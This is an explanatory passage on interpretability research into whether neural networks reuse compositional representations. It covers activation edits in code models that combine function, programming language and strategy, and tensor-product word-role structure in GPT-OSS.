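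The network learned to add plain numbers first, within about 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400 it suddenly got much better at looking up variables. But until about step 14,500 it still failed on sums with the variable *b* in an unfamiliar position, because the equals sign attended too weakly to *b*. During that period the addition step was already nearly perfect but did not always receive the right number, so a low score on the withheld cases would have been poor evidence that addition wasn't reusable.

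The detailed analysis covers one training run. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times, and the problematic variable was *k* instead of *b*. Exoo and colleagues report the same attention patterns in other runs and expect the same mechanism there.

The design also makes reuse unusually likely. Exoo and colleagues removed the per-position network from the first layer because the task didn't require it, which left only one component that could add. Zhang's transformer, by contrast, could store a fact in its lower layers but lack it in the upper layers, where it was needed to answer a two-step question. A larger network could learn to add in several places, some of which might work only for plain numbers.

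### Function, language and strategy in code models

Large models have room to store the same operation in many places, and computer code is a good way to test whether they reuse a single copy. Researchers can ask for the same function in many programming languages and run each answer to check it. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) treated a request as having three parts: the function, such as adding up the digits of a number; the programming language; and the strategy, either iteration (repeating a step in a loop) or recursion (having the function call itself).

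Each prompt begins with a description of the task and ends with the same instructions for every task. The model reads the whole prompt, and the researchers then block attention to the parts of the description that specify the task. If the model can still write the right program, the later positions must already hold the information it needs. Among 26 models tested on 310 coding problems, the models that were best at coding generally kept the most of their ability under this block.

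Christensen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the three models that did best in this test. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network with 13 billion parameters, because its running state is an obvious place to make an edit. As a control, they used Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code.

Suppose we want to change a request for the sum of a number's digits in Java into one for their product. We take the average suffix state when the prompt asks for the product in Haskell, and subtract the average state when it asks for the sum in Haskell. We do the same in each of the other languages except Java, and average the differences:

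edit = average over other languages of [*Z*(product, language) − *Z*(sum, language)]

Here *Z* is the set of vectors that the attention layers store at the suffix positions for later tokens to use. If these vectors fit the additive formula, Haskell's contribution is the same in both terms and cancels. The edit then represents only the change from sum to product, so it should work in Java even though it was computed without any Java prompts.

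Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three tests:

| Test | What the prompt asks for | What the edit supplies | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | The sum of the digits, in Java | The change from sum to product | The product of the digits, in Java |
| Installation | An unspecified function, in Java | The product function | The product of the digits, in Java |
| Composition | An unspecified function, in an unspecified language | The product function and Java, from two separate edits | The product of the digits, in Java |

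They also ran transport and installation with language and strategy edits. Composition is closest to our request for French verse. The function edit comes only from prompts in other languages, and the language edit only from prompts for other functions, so neither uses a prompt that combines the target function with the target language.

Most tests had 36 trials per model, and those involving strategy had 72. The functions were the sum of the digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the number of even digits. Python was never the target language, because all the models use it by default and would have scored too well. A trial counted as a success only if the program passed six tests and had the intended property.

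Christensen and colleagues chart the success rates for these tests but don't give exact figures. In the three selected models and RWKV-7, edits computed from other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits computed in the target context itself, and combining function with language still worked well. The controls included random vectors of matching length and edits towards the wrong function or language. Pythia showed no sign of reuse. With only 36 trials, a true success rate of 80% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 67% to 93%, so small differences between models mean little.

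Combining function, language and strategy in one prompt was much harder. Some decline is expected, since three independent edits that each worked 90% of the time would all work together only 73% of the time. But the strategy edits were also weak because the best way to iterate depends on the language.

In one case, the researchers took the state for iteration from a Haskell prompt and added it to a Java prompt. The model wrote valid Java, but it processed the digits as a stream and combined them with a reduction, as a Haskell programmer might. When the prompt asked directly for iteration in Java, the model wrote the program differently. The state for iteration therefore contained some information specific to Haskell, which would be an interaction between strategy and language in the additive formula. Averaging the state over several languages should remove much of this information, but it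 would also remove anything specific to the target language. That may be why strategy edits worked better when they came from the target language.

### Less similar prompts

The four functions in the main tests all process the digits of a number, and the descriptions used the same wording in the prompts that supplied an edit and those that received it. These similarities might explain part of the edits' success. When Christensen and colleagues used different wordings for the two sets of prompts, the edits still mostly worked, but less often. The drop was larger for edits computed only in the target language, perhaps because averaging over languages also removes some of the effect of particular wordings.

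A further experiment changed more at once. It used modifications such as squaring or doubling a result, and applied them to functions such as the sum, product or largest of the digits. To square the product of the digits in one language, for example, the edit had to come from other functions in other languages with other wordings. Each model had 160 trials:

| Model | Correct programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
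| RWKV-7 | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

None of the control edits produced the right program. These scores understate the effect of the edits, at least in RWKV-7, where 48 of the 49 failed programs visibly included the modification but contained an error. A model can respond to a state in a new combination and still fail the test, as with long lists of instructions.

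In Gemma-4-31B, a "square the result" edit taken from the sum produced squared products and squared maximums only over a limited range of edit strengths. Christensen and colleagues conclude that such edits work locally, and that the states for different functions do not form one regular grid in which the same step always has the same effect.

### From one example to other languages

A state can also come from a program the model has just read, instead of a description. Christensen and colleagues showed a model one program in one language, recorded the state at the suffix, and placed it in a prompt that had no example and asked for another language. They used only states from which the model could still write the program after they blocked attention to the example. Depending on the model, 93% to 100% of the transfers succeeded, and none of the controls did.

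The state could just be a compressed copy of the example, which the model then translates. To check this, Christensen and colleagues asked for the program in the same language as the example. With the example visible, Gemma-4-31B reproduced it word for word in 39 of 40 trials. When they installed the recorded state instead, 32 programs were correct but none was identical to the example, so the model probably hadn't stored the text. RWKV-7 reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials even from the installed state, so we can't rule out that it stored a copy.

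Averaging can also remove part of what we want to move. One invented function, "kanex", adds 1 to each digit before summing them. States from single examples usually transferred it correctly in Gemma-4-31B. But when the researchers averaged the states from several languages, the model wrote an ordinary digit sum every time. The average had lost the unusual step of adding 1, although every example included it.

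Christensen and colleagues also tested transfer by fine-tuning models on nine Python examples of an algorithm called "vantril" and then asking for it in nine other languages. The capable models wrote it correctly in several of them. Pythia learned it in Python but couldn't write it in any other language.

The name "vantril" is new, but the algorithm only counts the distinct digits in a number, an operation that had probably appeared in the models' training data under other descriptions. The models may have learned only a new name for something they could already express in every language. Kanex is a better test because its rule is unusual, and it too transferred to more than one language in the capable models. These results are what we'd expect from a shared representation, but because they are behavioural, they don't show where it is.

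### Two models with similar losses

Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial version of the coding task to find out what kind of training could produce reusable states. A program generates sequences of tokens from one of three "functions", which determine the pattern of symbols, and one of eight "languages", which determine some of the tokens that stand for those symbols. Every function occurs in every language. The sequences also contain runs of blank tokens, which give no information about the function or the language and can serve as the suffix.

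They trained two types of transformer on these sequences. One could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while the other could attend to all tokens so far. Both predicted the next token almost as well as possible, with average losses within about 0.0008 nats of the minimum (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). But on the composition test, the model with the short window scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.09. An ideal observer that knew neither the function nor the language would have scored 0.03.

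This is probably because the model with the short window can't attend to the beginning of a long sequence, so it has to pass information about the function and the language forward through the blank tokens. The other model can attend to the beginning from any position, so it doesn't need to store that information at the blanks. When the researchers blocked its attention to the description, it scored only 0.08, even when the description had named the right function and language. The edit failed because this model stored very little information at the blanks that an edit could change.

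The models also differed in depth, with eight layers in the first and four in the second, so the attention window may not explain the whole difference. Even so, two models can predict almost equally well while only one has a reusable state at a particular position.

A similar difference appeared among the large models. Edits at the suffix largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. When the description was still visible to the model, the edit was too weak to override it. When the description was hidden, the model became much worse at coding in general. Mistral-Small-3.2 may have reusable states elsewhere, for example at the tokens of the description or of the code it has already written.

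A failed edit is more informative if we first check that the site holds the information. We can block attention to the description and see whether the model still succeeds with its own, unedited state. If it does, but fails when we replace that state with one from another context, we have some evidence that the state doesn't transfer between contexts. If the model also fails with its own state, we learn almost nothing about reuse.

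### Words and their roles

The edits to function and language don't address how a model represents who does what in a sentence. If the activation for "John loves Mary" is just the sum of one vector for each word, "Mary loves John" has the same activation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) similarly points out that a network that reverses sequences such as 2, 1, 7 has to represent where each number is as well as which numbers are present.

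Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the late 1980s. Each word and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector. To represent a word in a role, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. To represent the whole sentence, we add up the results for all its words.

For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. If we leave out the verb, adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". With roles, the first becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and the second becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). These role vectors give each role its own two positions in the combined vector. In general, role vectors can overlap, and a further linear transformation can mix all the numbers, so the structure may not be visible in the activation.

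In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary language models represent structure in this way. They fitted the vectors and the transformation so that the formula approximated a model's activations as closely as possible. They then replaced the activations with the formula's output and let the model continue.

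Their most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They replaced the activations for the task's input at every layer, except for text that was the same in every example. The model's accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any of the six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The best version of the formula assumed that each word's activation also represents all the words before it, with roles suited to the task. A version that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse.

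The formula also allows small edits. McCoy and colleagues took the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object, and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, which changed words, numbers, variables or positions, the model gave the intended response 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits moved a relative clause from one noun to another, which required a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model made this change too.

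Editing the activation at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the activations at other positions were also edited. An experimenter who edited only one position might therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no reusable representation of the role.

### Pairings that the formula had not seen

The formula could fit the activations even if the model had an unrelated vector for every pairing, such as "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one loved". This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks with atomic features. To test whether the model works this way, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out of the data they used to fit the formula. For example, they might leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject but keep those with "scientist" in other roles. The formula then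 has to build the vector for the missing pairing from its vectors for "scientist" and for the subject role, which can work only if the model combines words and roles in a regular way.

Suppose a sentence contains three pairings that were not used to fit the formula, and the model has an unrelated vector for each. The best we could do is identify the three words and assign them to the three remaining roles at random. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this, so we'd be right one time in six. For *n* unseen pairings, the chance is 1/*n*!. With one unseen pairing, the word must go in the only role left, so the baseline is 100%. The test is therefore informative only with two or more.

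For larger numbers of unseen pairings, the formula did substantially better than this baseline on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. It also beat the baseline for lists and simple sentences in all seven language models that McCoy and colleagues tested, and for almost all the small networks they had trained to rearrange letters. The exception was a transformer that had to take letters alternately from the start and the end of a list. As a check, they applied the method to artificial models whose structure they knew. The method generalised to unseen pairings when the model combined words and roles systematically, but failed when the model stored each pairing separately.

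The formula only approximates the activations. McCoy and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network perfectly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real activations and 96% from the formula's imitations, even though it had trained only on the real ones. They take this as a sign that the activations contain the regular structure plus noise or other deviations that the formula leaves out.

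Although the pairings in these tests were new to the formula, the language models had probably seen them in training. GPT-OSS's training data, for example, must have included "scientist" as a subject many times. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network might have regularly arranged states for the pairings it was trained on but no suitable state for a new one. They give the example of word2vec, an older system that learns a separate vector for each word. Its vectors seemed to obey king − man + woman ≈ queen, but if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, the system would have had no useful vector for it, however regular the others were. Something similar could explain why networks with orderly representations still fail on benchmarks such as COGS.

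*Assign and Add* avoids this problem because its combinations were new to the network itself, but that network has only two layers. We could do the same in a large model with our invented cues, "velmar" for French and "tosk" for capitals, which never occur together in training. We would compute the "velmar" vector from requests without "tosk", add it to a request with "tosk", and compare the answer with the model's answer to an ordinary prompt containing both words. If the edit produced French in capitals and the ordinary prompt did not, then later layers could use the two representations together, and the model would be failing to form them correctly from the prompt.
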